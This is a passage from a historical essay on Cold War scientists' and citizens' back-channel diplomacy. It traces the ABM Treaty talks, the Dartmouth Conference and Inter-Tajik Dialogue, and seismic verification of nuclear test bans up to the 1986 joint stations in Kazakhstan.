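He repeated this in June, when he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. At lunch McNamara lectured him on why missile defences were destabilising, which left Kosygin "bemused", according to the National Security Archive (2021). In Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, an official summary of the talks, Kosygin said that he would agree with McNamara if the Americans would consider offensive and defensive weapons together, though writers often say that he rejected the idea at Glassboro. McNamara and Johnson answered that they already considered the two together. Johnson then asked twice when and where negotiators could meet, and Kosygin replied that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to come first.

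That August, Dobrynin privately told the American ambassador in Moscow that McNamara should have spoken to Kosygin alone. He said it was hard for a diplomat to argue about missile defence with people who kept raising technical points. The ambassador thought he meant the Soviet military, and concluded that there had been a long debate inside the government. An academician whom the leadership trusted would have been useful in that debate.

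In September McNamara announced a light defence, costing about $5 billion and aimed at China. In the same speech he condemned the "mad momentum" of the arms race and called for talks.

### The Doty group in Moscow

Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist and Pugwash regular, led the American half of the Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that grew out of Pugwash in the mid-1960s. There, a dozen or so people could talk for days. The American members kept in close touch with their government. In October 1967 Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara that his most frequent contacts were Foster at the arms control agency, Llewellyn Thompson at the State Department and John McNaughton at the Pentagon. McNaughton had died that summer, and Doty wanted to know who should take his place.

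The group met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. Doty had sent Millionshchikov a draft agenda on missile systems, parity and each side's tendency to overreact. Millionshchikov said he accepted it but then read out a rather different one that included the Vietnam War, which took up most of the second day. About ten more people, some of them officials, sat in the back row and said nothing. An American participant's minutes, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, are the best surviving evidence of what the two sides told each other.

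Doty called mutual deterrence "an unpleasant code by which to live", but one that had worked. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, told the Soviet members that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences and might be overreacting. Two Soviet engineers, Anatoly Blagonravov and Aleksandr Shchukin, were unconvinced. Blagonravov argued that designers would keep improving offensive missiles whatever the other side did about defence, though he conceded that defences might affect the number of missiles.

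The Soviet members were much more impressed that the Americans were now talking about offence and defence together, which several of them welcomed as new. The historian Vladimir Khvostov contrasted it with what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov said that his American colleagues had shifted their views and that he was very satisfied with the change. The shift matched official US policy, since Johnson had accepted the Soviet condition eleven months earlier.

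Still, Soviet experts close to their government evidently had not understood or believed the American offer. If the silent men in the back row reported that the Americans meant it, the meeting did something useful that Johnson's letters and the Glassboro lunch had not. Kosygin's government agreed to talks six months later.

The group also came close to outlining an agreement. Jerome Wiesner, by then out of government, said that the number of launchers was the only workable basis for limits. Doty suggested that each side have the same number of interceptors and radars, low enough not to upset the balance. Shchukin objected that such a system would be a cobweb, too weak to stop anything. The closing list of eleven questions included whether to treat defences of cities and of missile sites separately, and what limits the two countries could agree without inspectors on each other's territory.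 Millionshchikov said that the questions were not ready for governments, because if he took them to a leader he would have to sit an examination like a student.

### The treaty and how the parties checked it

On 1 July 1968 Johnson announced that the two governments would open talks. A contemporary American broadcast, reprinted as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), called the Soviet agreement sudden and attributed it to McNamara's speech the previous September. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. Soviet negotiators then argued for strict limits on missile defence, using much the same reasoning about stability that Kosygin had dismissed.

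Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, together with an interim agreement that froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The treaty forbade either country to defend its whole territory against ballistic missiles. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each could have two sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, one to protect the capital and the other a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors and 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior.

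These limits suited the available means of checking, since launchers and large radars are visible from space and take years to build. Under Article XII, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each party was to check compliance using its own national technical means. Neither could interfere with the other's means, a rule that protected satellites, or deliberately conceal things from them. However, a country did not have to change its normal construction practices, so it could keep working under a roof where it had always done so.

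Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two countries met privately to deal with doubts about compliance, though it could not punish anyone. According to the official American commentary reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side either stopped the activity the Americans had questioned or supplied information that settled their concern. In 1977 both countries agreed that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

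A harder case came in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty. Verification had worked, since the Americans found the radar before the Soviet Union could use it, but getting an admission took six years of argument. The treaty was a verifiable commitment in the full sense, and it lasted 30 years. It ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*.

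Little of this machinery came from the scientists' meetings. The test ban already relied on national technical means. In his paper for the Moscow meeting, Wiesner explained that Americans had moved away from inspection because the Soviet Union disliked it, which suggests that the group was adapting to what governments would accept. The paper's closing list included nothing like the ban on interference or the commission, both of which came out of the official talks. Equal low ceilings and the distinction between cities and missile sites appear in the minutes of December 1967, but Cleveland's statement shows that American officials were weighing the defence of missile sites as a separate option by early 1967.

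### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista made the fullest case that they did, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). His argument has four steps:

1. American scientists concluded that missile defences were destabilising.
2. They persuaded influential Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and at the smaller meetings that Pugwash made possible.
3. Those scientists passed the argument to Soviet leaders.
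4. The leaders agreed to limit defences because of it.

The Dyson and Meselson letters support the claim about American scientists and show that the argument originated in the United States. Pugwash spread it abroad but did not help create it.

There is good evidence that at least one important Soviet scientist, Millionshchikov, changed his mind about limiting missile defence. He was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with Americans, according to two American scientists who met him before and after. The 1967 minutes complicate this, since he still insisted that offence and defence go together and said it was the Americans who had changed. But he no longer dismissed limits on defence, and he wanted to discuss how to keep missile defences thin. Personal contact probably mattered, because a Soviet reader who found the same argument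 in American journals would see it applied to American security and could not question the author.

Some Soviet citizens came to favour limits on missile defence without Pugwash's influence. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb whose secret work kept him away from such conferences, wrote to the party leadership in July 1967 and urged it to accept the American proposal for a moratorium on missile defences. Historians have found no more direct case of a Soviet scientist advising his leaders on the question, and it owed nothing to track two. But Sakharov was unusually independent, and the leaders ignored his advice.

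There is no such letter for the Pugwash scientists. Evangelista relies instead on evidence that they had the opportunity to influence Soviet leaders. Members of the Soviet group had access to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials who handled arms control. They worked under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, whom the leaders respected. Keldysh gave the Moscow group lunch in December 1967. One Soviet participant worked for the KGB. When a leading scientist and a military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967, political leaders took notice. American officials also believed that the channel worked. Cleveland told NATO that Soviet officials and scholars had encountered the argument "through such forums as the Pugwash meetings" and understood it well enough to publish rebuttals.

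Those rebuttals show where the last step is weak. Kosygin understood the argument in February 1967 and still rejected it, so understanding alone did not change Soviet policy. Something must have made limits attractive between 1967 and 1969, and there are at least three possible causes besides persuasion.

The most obvious explanation is that the defences did not work. Cleveland noted that the Soviet programme had moved at an irregular pace, as if its engineers had made a false start and gone back to research. A full system would have cost $20 billion or more, and American missiles with several warheads threatened to overwhelm it. If Soviet advisers had concluded by 1969 that no useful defence was possible, their leaders lost almost nothing by giving up the right to build one, whatever they thought about stability. If some advisers still hoped for a breakthrough, the leaders needed another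 reason, and the scientists' argument was the best one available. The evidence does not settle which was true. Technical pessimism was also partly connected to the dialogues, because Ruina and Wiesner, who had advised their own government against deployment, told Soviet colleagues how easily an attacker could confuse a defence.

American missile defence programmes may have counted for more. In June 1967, when Kosygin was at Glassboro, the United States had no plan to deploy a defence. By the time SALT opened it had a programme called Safeguard, whose long-range interceptor was more advanced than the Soviet one. Even a Soviet leader with no interest in strategic theory could see the point of stopping a race that his country might lose. In August 1969 a Senate attempt to block Safeguard failed on a tied vote. Both governments then had a reason to settle, because neither could be sure whether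 Congress would keep funding the programme. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* explains that Nixon's officials valued the treaty mainly as a way to check the Soviet missile threat.

Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms control success for its own sake. This made them more willing to accept some agreement, but it does not by itself explain why they pressed for tight limits on missile defence.

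Two people link the dialogue to the treaty more concretely than the argument about ideas does. Shchukin, who had called a small defence a cobweb in December 1967, joined the Soviet delegation at SALT. Henry Kissinger, who had spent much of the Moscow meeting explaining American policy in Vietnam, became Nixon's national security adviser in 1969 and negotiated with Dobrynin through a back channel. Both had heard the other side's case at length before they had any authority to bargain. It is impossible to say how much this changed the treaty's terms.

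Soviet policy after 1972 gives Evangelista some further support. When the two countries signed the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1991, the Soviet Union declared that START would hold only while both kept to the ABM Treaty, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000). Self-interest could explain this, since the Americans were the ones planning new defences. But the declaration rests on the principle that defences undermine limits on offensive missiles, an idea Soviet delegates had not thought worth analysing in 1964.

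The scientists' talks probably helped, mostly by making the argument against missile defence familiar to Soviet experts before their government had a reason to adopt it. The evidence is better than for the test ban because the idea ended up in a treaty. As with the black box, the evidence is weakest on what Soviet scientists told their leaders. I would not call the talks necessary, because Foster, Johnson and McNamara were making the same case officially and American programmes gave Moscow a motive to listen.

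### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland raised the idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, though Pugwash's admirers sometimes credit Pugwash with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 too. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A Pugwash working group at Dubrovnik in 1963 recommended that the IAEA take full control of transfers of nuclear material between countries, which is close to part of what the treaty later required.

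The one piece of direct evidence for influence comes from Vasily Emelyanov, a senior figure in the Soviet atomic energy programme, who told the Moscow meeting that Wiesner and others had helped him overcome his doubts about the IAEA's controls. By then, however, the governments were negotiating the treaty themselves. According to the Office of the Historian, Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, had discussed it with Gromyko at Glassboro. The remaining dispute was over the article on safeguards, because West Germany and other American allies wanted their own European agency, Euratom, to do the inspecting. The scientists in Moscow could urge their governments to hurry but could not settle a dispute within the Western alliance. On 18 January 1968, less than three weeks after they went home, the American and Soviet governments presented identical drafts with the missing article filled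 in.

The Soviet geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov reminded the Moscow meeting that no Pugwash proposal had been carried out, citing the complete test ban and the non-proliferation treaty as examples. The treaty opened for signature six months later, on the day Johnson announced the missile talks.

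## The Dartmouth Conference and its offshoots, 1960 to today

The Dartmouth Conference ran alongside Pugwash for much of the cold war. Most of its members were editors, bankers, professors and retired diplomats who talked mainly about politics. They had no technical subject in common, unlike the scientists who argued about interceptors and radars in Moscow in 1967. The Dartmouth members' influence is harder to trace, because political advice is harder to identify in a treaty than a technical proposal such as a sealed seismometer.

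### Citizens instead of scientists

Norman Cousins, the magazine editor who later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, arranged the first meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the autumn of 1960. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *International Amity* (1975) traces the series to a suggestion by President Eisenhower. But George Sherry, an American participant, said in Russian Peace and Democracy's *George Sherry (Dartmouth Group)* (1992) that the idea was Cousins's, and that Eisenhower gave his blessing and asked the college to host the meeting.

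The Ford Foundation paid for the 1960 conference, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *US-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). The American group included former senator William Benton, economist Walt Rostow, and George Kennan, the diplomat who had framed the policy of containing the Soviet Union. Participants like these could reach officials directly. Within three months of the conference, Rostow was working in Kennedy's White House, and Kennan soon became ambassador to Yugoslavia.

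Two Moscow research institutes did most of the organising on the Soviet side. Their leading figures were Georgy Arbatov, an expert on the United States, and Yevgeny Primakov, a Middle East specialist who later became Russia's prime minister. James Voorhees, who wrote a history of the conference, notes in *The Value of Dialogue Between Adversaries* (2015) that Soviet members could not stray far from official positions.

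The meetings stopped in 1964, during the Vietnam War, and resumed in 1969, when the Kettering Foundation of Ohio joined. The foundation funded the American side for decades. Sherry said that its officials and a few senior participants chose the members.

Dartmouth was bilateral and more private than Pugwash, which drew scientists from many countries and ended its conferences with a public statement. In 1984, 18 Americans and 12 Soviets met for four days to discuss political relations, arms control, economics and regional conflicts. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Off the Record*, they met behind closed doors and issued no statement, though Kettering later published the substance of the talks. Privacy probably helped participants speak frankly, but it left historians with nothing like Pugwash's London statement of 1962, which Khrushchev could quote to Kennedy three weeks later.

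### Saunders and sustained dialogue

In the early 1980s the conference set up standing task forces on arms control and regional conflicts. Alla Bobrysheva, who worked with Cousins for thirty years, dated the first working groups to the 1970s in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Alla Bobroshova interview*. One of them, on the Middle East, grew into the group on regional conflicts. The task forces were small and met between the main conferences, so their members could resume work on a problem where they had left off.

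Harold Saunders, who led the regional group with Primakov for a time, had been an American assistant secretary of state and had helped negotiate the Camp David accords between Egypt and Israel. He came to think that negotiators often fail because they work on the issues and ignore the relationship between the parties. He divided the relationship into five parts that a moderator could examine separately: how people identify themselves, what they want, what power they have, how they see the other side, and how the two sides usually behave towards each other.

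His method, "sustained dialogue", brings the same people back again and again, so that questions left open at one meeting become the agenda for the next. Slim (2005), in *The Sustained Dialogue Process in Tajikistan*, who worked at the institute that Saunders founded, describes five stages:

1. Organisers look for people willing to sit down with an adversary, until a group agrees to meet.
2. Participants air their grievances, list the main problems and choose which to examine. Moderators call this "dumping".
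3. They analyse those problems and the relationships behind them. By now they should be talking with each other instead of at each other.
4. They design a scenario: what stands in the way of a solution, and which steps would remove it.
5. They act, by writing joint memoranda, starting projects or carrying the ideas back to their own side.

Slim presents the stages as a guide for moderators, not a timetable. Bobrysheva was more skeptical, saying that at the Dartmouth Conference "nobody ever thought of step one, step two, step three". The scheme is probably best read as Saunders's own interpretation of years of meetings. Slim also accepts the common criticism that the method involves people who already want to cooperate and leaves out hardliners.

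### What the cold war meetings can claim

Participants credit the conference with helping to open up trade, travel and cultural exchange between the two countries, and with easing regional crises. The timing weakens the claims about culture and travel, because the two governments signed a cultural exchange agreement in January 1958, nearly three years before the first meeting, and an agreement on direct flights in November 1966, while the meetings were suspended. The strongest link to trade is David Rockefeller, a regular participant who ran Chase Manhattan, which opened a Moscow office in 1973. But a bank of that size had its own reasons to be there and its own ways of reaching Soviet officials.

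In 1972 the Soviet Union imposed a heavy tax on educated citizens who wanted to emigrate, most of them Jews. Students at Dartmouth College protested quietly during the seventh conference, and some participants also raised the issue. Moscow eased the tax soon afterwards, and Cousins called the college's president to say he was convinced that this was a response. *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US-Soviet Understanding*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports this story, but no Soviet document supports it. Congress was threatening at the time to withhold trade benefits because of the tax, which gave Moscow a much stronger reason to relent.

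On regional crises, Primakov recalled "considerable progress in designing measures" for the Middle East, though he admitted that policymakers did not always pay attention. He cited no official agreement containing them.

Voorhees writes that Reagan's secretary of state Alexander Haig used the conference to pass messages, and that his successor, George Shultz, used what he learned from it about Soviet attitudes to improve relations in 1984. Voorhees cites no document for either claim. A document supporting the claim about Shultz would be interesting, because he had been impatient with unofficial initiatives while in office. Reagan had already called publicly for a better working relationship with Moscow in January 1984, so at most the information helped a policy that had other causes.

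### The Inter-Tajik Dialogue

The best-documented case comes from the civil war in Tajikistan, which began in 1992, a year after the country became independent. By the end of 1992, militias with Russian and Uzbek support had driven a coalition of Islamists, democrats and regional groups out of the capital. The war killed more than 50,000 people by most estimates. In early 1993 the two sides were hardly in contact, and members of the regional conflicts task force decided to try Saunders's method.

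They approached more than a hundred Tajikistanis, looking for people of the second or third rank who could explore ideas more freely than their leaders. From these they formed a core of ten to fifteen, split between supporters of the government and the opposition. Most of the opposition members were living in exile in Moscow, where the group first met on 23 and 24 March 1993. Three Americans and three Russians ran the sessions. The public can read a full account of that meeting and a list of those present, more than most track two groups have left, in Saunders's papers at George Mason University, catalogued as Saunders (1993), *Tajik Dialogue*.

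Conciliation Resources' *Inter-Tajik Dialogue* describes how the talks developed. For three meetings the participants mostly blamed each other for the war. Then one of them remarked that they should work out how to start a negotiation about getting refugees home. In October 1993 they took up the obvious obstacle, that nobody could speak for the whole opposition. Two months later opposition leaders met in Tehran and agreed on a common platform. Two members of the Dialogue signed it, and four joined the new steering committee (Slim says five). In January 1994 the opposition members brought the platform to the Dialogue, where the other side questioned them about it for two days and then promised to report to the government. In February the government accepted a United Nations invitation to negotiate.

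A senior Tajik official later said that after the Dialogue's first six meetings, no one could credibly claim that the two sides could not negotiate. But the sixth meeting took place in March, after the government had agreed to negotiate. The government was also under diplomatic pressure and knew how much harm the war was doing.

At the March meeting the group wrote the first of its joint memoranda, addressed to the negotiators. Saunders (1999) records in *The Inter-Tajik Dialogue* that ten memoranda from the years up to 1997 were published that year in Tajik, Russian and English. Historians can therefore compare the proposals with the official texts, which is seldom possible for the American–Soviet meetings.

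| What the Dialogue proposed | When | What happened in the official process |
|---|---|---|
| Four working groups: refugees, political change, disarmament, economic recovery | March 1994 | The commission that carried out the peace agreement had four subcommissions: refugee, political, military and legal |
| A transitional period after the war | From March 1995 | The 1997 agreement adopted one |
| A consultative forum for all the country's peoples | From summer 1995 | Both leaders endorsed it in 1996, but nobody created it |
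| An understanding on sharing power among regions, parties and nationalities | May 1996 | The government promised the opposition a share of posts |

The matches are real but not very distinctive, since any mediator would have put refugees and disarmament on the agenda and many peace agreements have a transitional period. Members of the Dialogue who also sat in the official talks say that the Dialogue discussed these ideas first. The last row shows how much an idea can narrow between the Dialogue and the official talks. The Dialogue wanted a settlement among regions, while the negotiators divided posts between the two armed camps and excluded a faction based in the northern city of Khujand. In November 1998 a rebel commander from that faction briefly occupied the centre of the city with more than a thousand troops.

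The overlap in people between the Dialogue and the official talks is easier to establish. One government delegate and two opposition delegates at the first official round in 1994 belonged to the Dialogue, and four of its members later sat on the 26-member reconciliation commission. Gerd Merrem, the United Nations envoy who mediated the official talks and had little reason to exaggerate the Dialogue's role, wrote in 1999 that it had "clearly facilitated compromise at the negotiation table".

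Outside pressure did more to end the war than the Dialogue did. In *Tajikistan Case Study*, written for the British government, Heathershaw and Mullojonov (2018) point to a military stalemate and to the Taliban's advance in Afghanistan, which alarmed Russia and Iran and led them to push their respective clients towards a deal. The opposition's Afghan hosts told it to leave by the end of 1996. Heathershaw and Mullojonov acknowledge that the Dialogue helped the opposition to organise itself and began to build some consensus, though one of the two works they cite for this is by Saunders. It seems that the Dialogue helped to start talks in 1994, but that the timing and terms of the deal three years later owed more to the powers around Tajikistan.

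### How the 1997 agreement was monitored

The two sides signed the General Agreement in Moscow on 27 June 1997. Its protocols contained undertakings specific enough that a breach could be identified. According to the United States Institute of Peace's *General Agreement on the Establishment of Peace and National Accord in Tajikistan* (1997), the signing followed six meetings between the president, Emomali Rahmonov, and the opposition leader, Said Abdullo Nuri, and eight rounds of talks.

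The military protocol, which Russia's ambassador sent to the Security Council (Lavrov 1997, *Letter dated 10 March 1997*), gave opposition fighters two months to gather at ten named places. Officials would register and count them there, then list and lock away their weapons. Units based in Afghanistan had to cross the border unarmed. All the opposition's units were to join the national forces within six months and be fully merged with them by July 1998.

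A second protocol reserved 30 per cent of executive posts and a quarter of the seats on the electoral commission for the opposition (Kharrazi, 1997, *Letter dated 28 May 1997*, from Iran's ambassador). Eight neighbouring and regional states, including Russia and Iran, became "political and moral guarantors". Their ambassadors formed a contact group in the capital to report violations and suggest remedies. The United Nations Security Council told its observer mission to investigate ceasefire violations and monitor the gathering and disarming of fighters.

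The checks on the agreement worked better than its enforcement. By the end of 1998 the commission had registered 6,238 fighters but collected only 2,119 weapons, about one for every three men. Observers noticed the gap early, yet the authorities declared disarmament complete in August 1999. Heathershaw and Mullojonov judge that the government never fully met the 30 per cent quota, although some opposition leaders did receive senior posts. The agreement did end the large-scale fighting, and Rahmonov went on to build an authoritarian state.

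This was a verifiable commitment, and a track two group had helped prepare the way for it, but the inventories, deadlines and observers came from the official negotiations.

### Revival, and what the meetings were for

The main American–Russian conference stopped in 1990, but the regional task force continued. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Washington suspended much of its routine official contact with Moscow, and the Americans proposed reviving the full conference. By mid-2015 the Sustained Dialogue Institute counted 142 three-day meetings in the whole series. Kettering paid for the American side, and Feldmann, in *Amid growing tensions with Russia, a push for meaningful dialogue*, reports that a foundation belonging to Yuri Shafranik, a former Russian energy minister, paid for the Russians. Neither group depended on the other's money, unlike many Arab participants in the Middle Eastern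 dialogues.

In March 2015 participants recommended a Russian–American contact group on the flow of fighters and money to Islamic State. Voorhees could only wonder what influence this had. In 2017 some of the Americans met Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, in Moscow, according to the Wilson Center's *Moscow and Washington*. In an undated appeal, *Обращение участников Дартмутской конференции к правительствам России и США* (Collins, Mathews and colleagues), the four co-chairs urged their governments to start talks at once on matters of "existential" importance, but proposed no terms that either government could check.

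*How US-Russian citizens' diplomacy caught fire* (Feldmann, 2021), the latest press report on the conference, appeared the week before Biden met Putin in Geneva in June 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine eight months later. The organisers seem to have announced neither a later meeting nor an end to the series, so its present status is unclear. Some unofficial contact continues elsewhere. In 2025 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, took over a track two series for American, Russian and Chinese experts (Stimson Center, *The Trialogue*).

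Dartmouth's American–Russian meetings have produced no verifiable commitment, and their defenders say they were never meant to. *Breaking Barriers in United States-Russia Relations*, a book by the long-time participant Philip Stewart, sets out Kettering's view that a country's security depends heavily on the quality of its relations with others, and that only persistent contact can teach people how to improve them. David Mathews, Kettering's president, told reporters that the job was to imagine "solutions where there are none", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-Russian citizens’ diplomacy, with a side of skeet-shooting*. Voorhees makes a more modest claim, writing that dialogue rarely dissolves a disagreement but can show each side why the other holds its view.

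The reply is reasonable, and the Tajik case partly supports it, since people who had argued in the Dialogue went on to negotiate. But almost no outcome could count against it. Relations between Washington and Moscow broke down in 2014 and again in 2022, and a defender can always say that they would have been worse without the meetings. It is still possible to check whether participants later took part in official talks and whether their proposals appeared there. The Tajik group meets both criteria. The evidence for the revived conference is a conversation with a deputy minister and a set of recommendations that neither government is known to have adopted.

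## Joint experiments on seismic monitoring and warhead detection, 1985–1996

By the mid-1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute over nuclear testing that physicists could settle with measurements. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed by Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had never approved the treaty, but both governments said they were observing it. The Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and would not consider a complete ban until the two sides had better ways to measure each other's explosions.

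The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests was set for political rather than seismological reasons. Nixon's arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. Henry Kissinger then raised it to 150 because the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could detect and identify explosions of any of these sizes from outside the testing country. The dispute was over whether they could measure an explosion's size accurately enough to tell a permitted test from a violation.

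### How a lawful test could look three times too large

Seismologists estimate the yield of a nuclear test in two steps. They measure the P wave, the fastest seismic wave, at many distant stations and average the results into a magnitude, which rises by one unit for each tenfold increase in the size of the wave. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield. American seismologists had fitted theirs mainly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the P wave. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there.

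Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, with m for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons:

- Nevada, from a 1981 study by Murphy: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk, from a 1992 study by Ringdal and colleagues: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08, where 2.176 is the logarithm of 150. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kilotons. By the same arithmetic, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a breach.

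The constants vary a little between studies. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives 3.87 and 0.86 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.77 for Kazakhstan. These constants put the same test at about 420 kilotons, though the fits cover only yields below 150 kilotons.

Specialists had long before seen evidence that explosions of the same size could shake the ground more strongly at some sites than at others. In 1960 the Soviet delegation in Geneva reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive had shaken the ground as strongly as a five-kiloton bomb in Nevada. Albert Latter, the physicist who had worked out how to muffle a bomb, rejected the figure because the Soviets gave no details, but Khalturin and colleagues consider it understandable given the difference between the sites. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton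 bomb called Longshot under an Alaskan island, and the formula used for Nevada tests estimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

American analysts therefore subtracted a correction from Soviet magnitudes, and the argument was over how large it should be. With the first pair of formulas, the magnitudes of a 150-kiloton test at the two sites differ by 0.4 units. An analyst who subtracted only 0.2 would estimate a 150-kiloton Soviet test at about 265 kilotons.

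The treaty required each country, on ratification, to hand over the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, which would have shown how large the correction should be. But some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the yield estimates, and it was June 1988 before the two countries exchanged the data that could have removed that doubt.

The evidence for Soviet cheating did not hold up. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the charges to a failure to correct properly for the difference in geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that, with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but all were within the scatter expected from random error. Paine worked for a group that campaigned for a test ban, but the later formulas support him. *Test ban compliance*, published in *Science*, argued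 the opposing case that distant seismometers could not measure yields accurately enough for effective verification. Its criticism of the margin of error was fair, but that uncertainty was not evidence of a violation.

### Muffled explosions

A complete ban raises a different problem, because a country that cheated would try to hide the whole test. A bomb buried in solid rock crushes and cracks everything around it, and this motion sends out the seismic wave. Decoupling weakens the wave by hanging the bomb in a cavern large enough for the hot gas to spread out before it reaches the walls. The pressure then stays below what the rock can bear, and the walls only flex.

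Opponents of a test ban claimed that decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of 300. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) calls the claim exaggerated. The best direct measurement came in 1966, when American testers fired a 0.38-kiloton bomb in a cavern that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in Mississippi salt. The signal was about 70 times weaker than the same bomb would have produced in solid salt.

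The Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 4.97 for a five-kiloton explosion in solid rock. Dividing the signal by the claimed decoupling factor of 300 lowers the magnitude by 2.48, to about 2.5. Dividing it by the measured factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by 1.85, to about 3.1, close to the 3 to 3.5 that Khalturin and colleagues give for a fully decoupled test of about that size. The Norwegian seismologist Ringdal (1989) judged that a single array in Norway could detect explosions near Semipalatinsk down to magnitude 3.0 or lower. The array would therefore probably have missed a five-kiloton test if the factor were 300, but would have just detected it if the factor were 70. The measured factor comes from a very small explosion in 1966, so it may not hold for larger ones. Hiding the test would also require a cavern about 85 metres across and a place to dispose of the excavated salt.

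Detecting a tremor is not enough to identify it as a nuclear test, since small earthquakes and mining blasts are common at magnitude 3. High-frequency waves help because explosions produce relatively more of them than earthquakes do, and because setting off a bomb in a cavern muffles them less than low-frequency waves. On 14 September 1979, a distant earthquake dominated the low frequencies on a Norwegian recording, but a half-kiloton Soviet test stood out at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz. High-frequency waves fade with distance, however, so seismologists wanted instruments inside the Soviet Union.

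### The stations in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification.

Soviet physicists who wanted a ban already had American contacts. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a close adviser to Gorbachev, and Roald Sagdeev, director of its Space Research Institute, had discussed arms control with members of the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up in 1980 to talk with foreign counterparts. Its members included Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, physicists who had advised Washington on nuclear weapons. Sagdeev and his American co-authors write that he and Velikhov benefited from these talks, but they do not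 name a decision that resulted. Velikhov also formed a committee of Soviet scientists that exchanged visits with the Federation of American Scientists, whose chairman was Frank von Hippel.

At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said. On 22 May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow that he and von Hippel had organised, Thomas Cochran made a more detailed proposal, for American and Soviet scientists to run seismic stations together around both countries' test sites. Cochran was a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Velikhov did need his government's approval, and he sought it over a weekend. By 28 May he had signed an agreement with NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind.

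Cochran (1987) recalls in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, mostly from American foundations. Charles Archambeau, a seismologist who had already designed a monitoring scheme for an international group of parliamentarians, recruited colleagues from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. They set up the first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July and added others at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were about 200 kilometres from the test site.

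Documents link the Soviet scientists to decisions in the Kremlin, which is evidence that Evangelista's account of missile defence lacks. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010), which draws on the files of a Central Committee official, reports that Velikhov pushed hard for the stations against strong opposition from the military. The formal approval, *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), has the same date as the first station. The party leadership endorsed the scientists' agreement, told the foreign ministry to inform Washington, and ordered the propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and television coverage from a station. The idea clearly came from the scientists, and officials took it up within weeks because it served a policy Gorbachev already had, since the stations answered Reagan's main argument against the Soviet moratorium.

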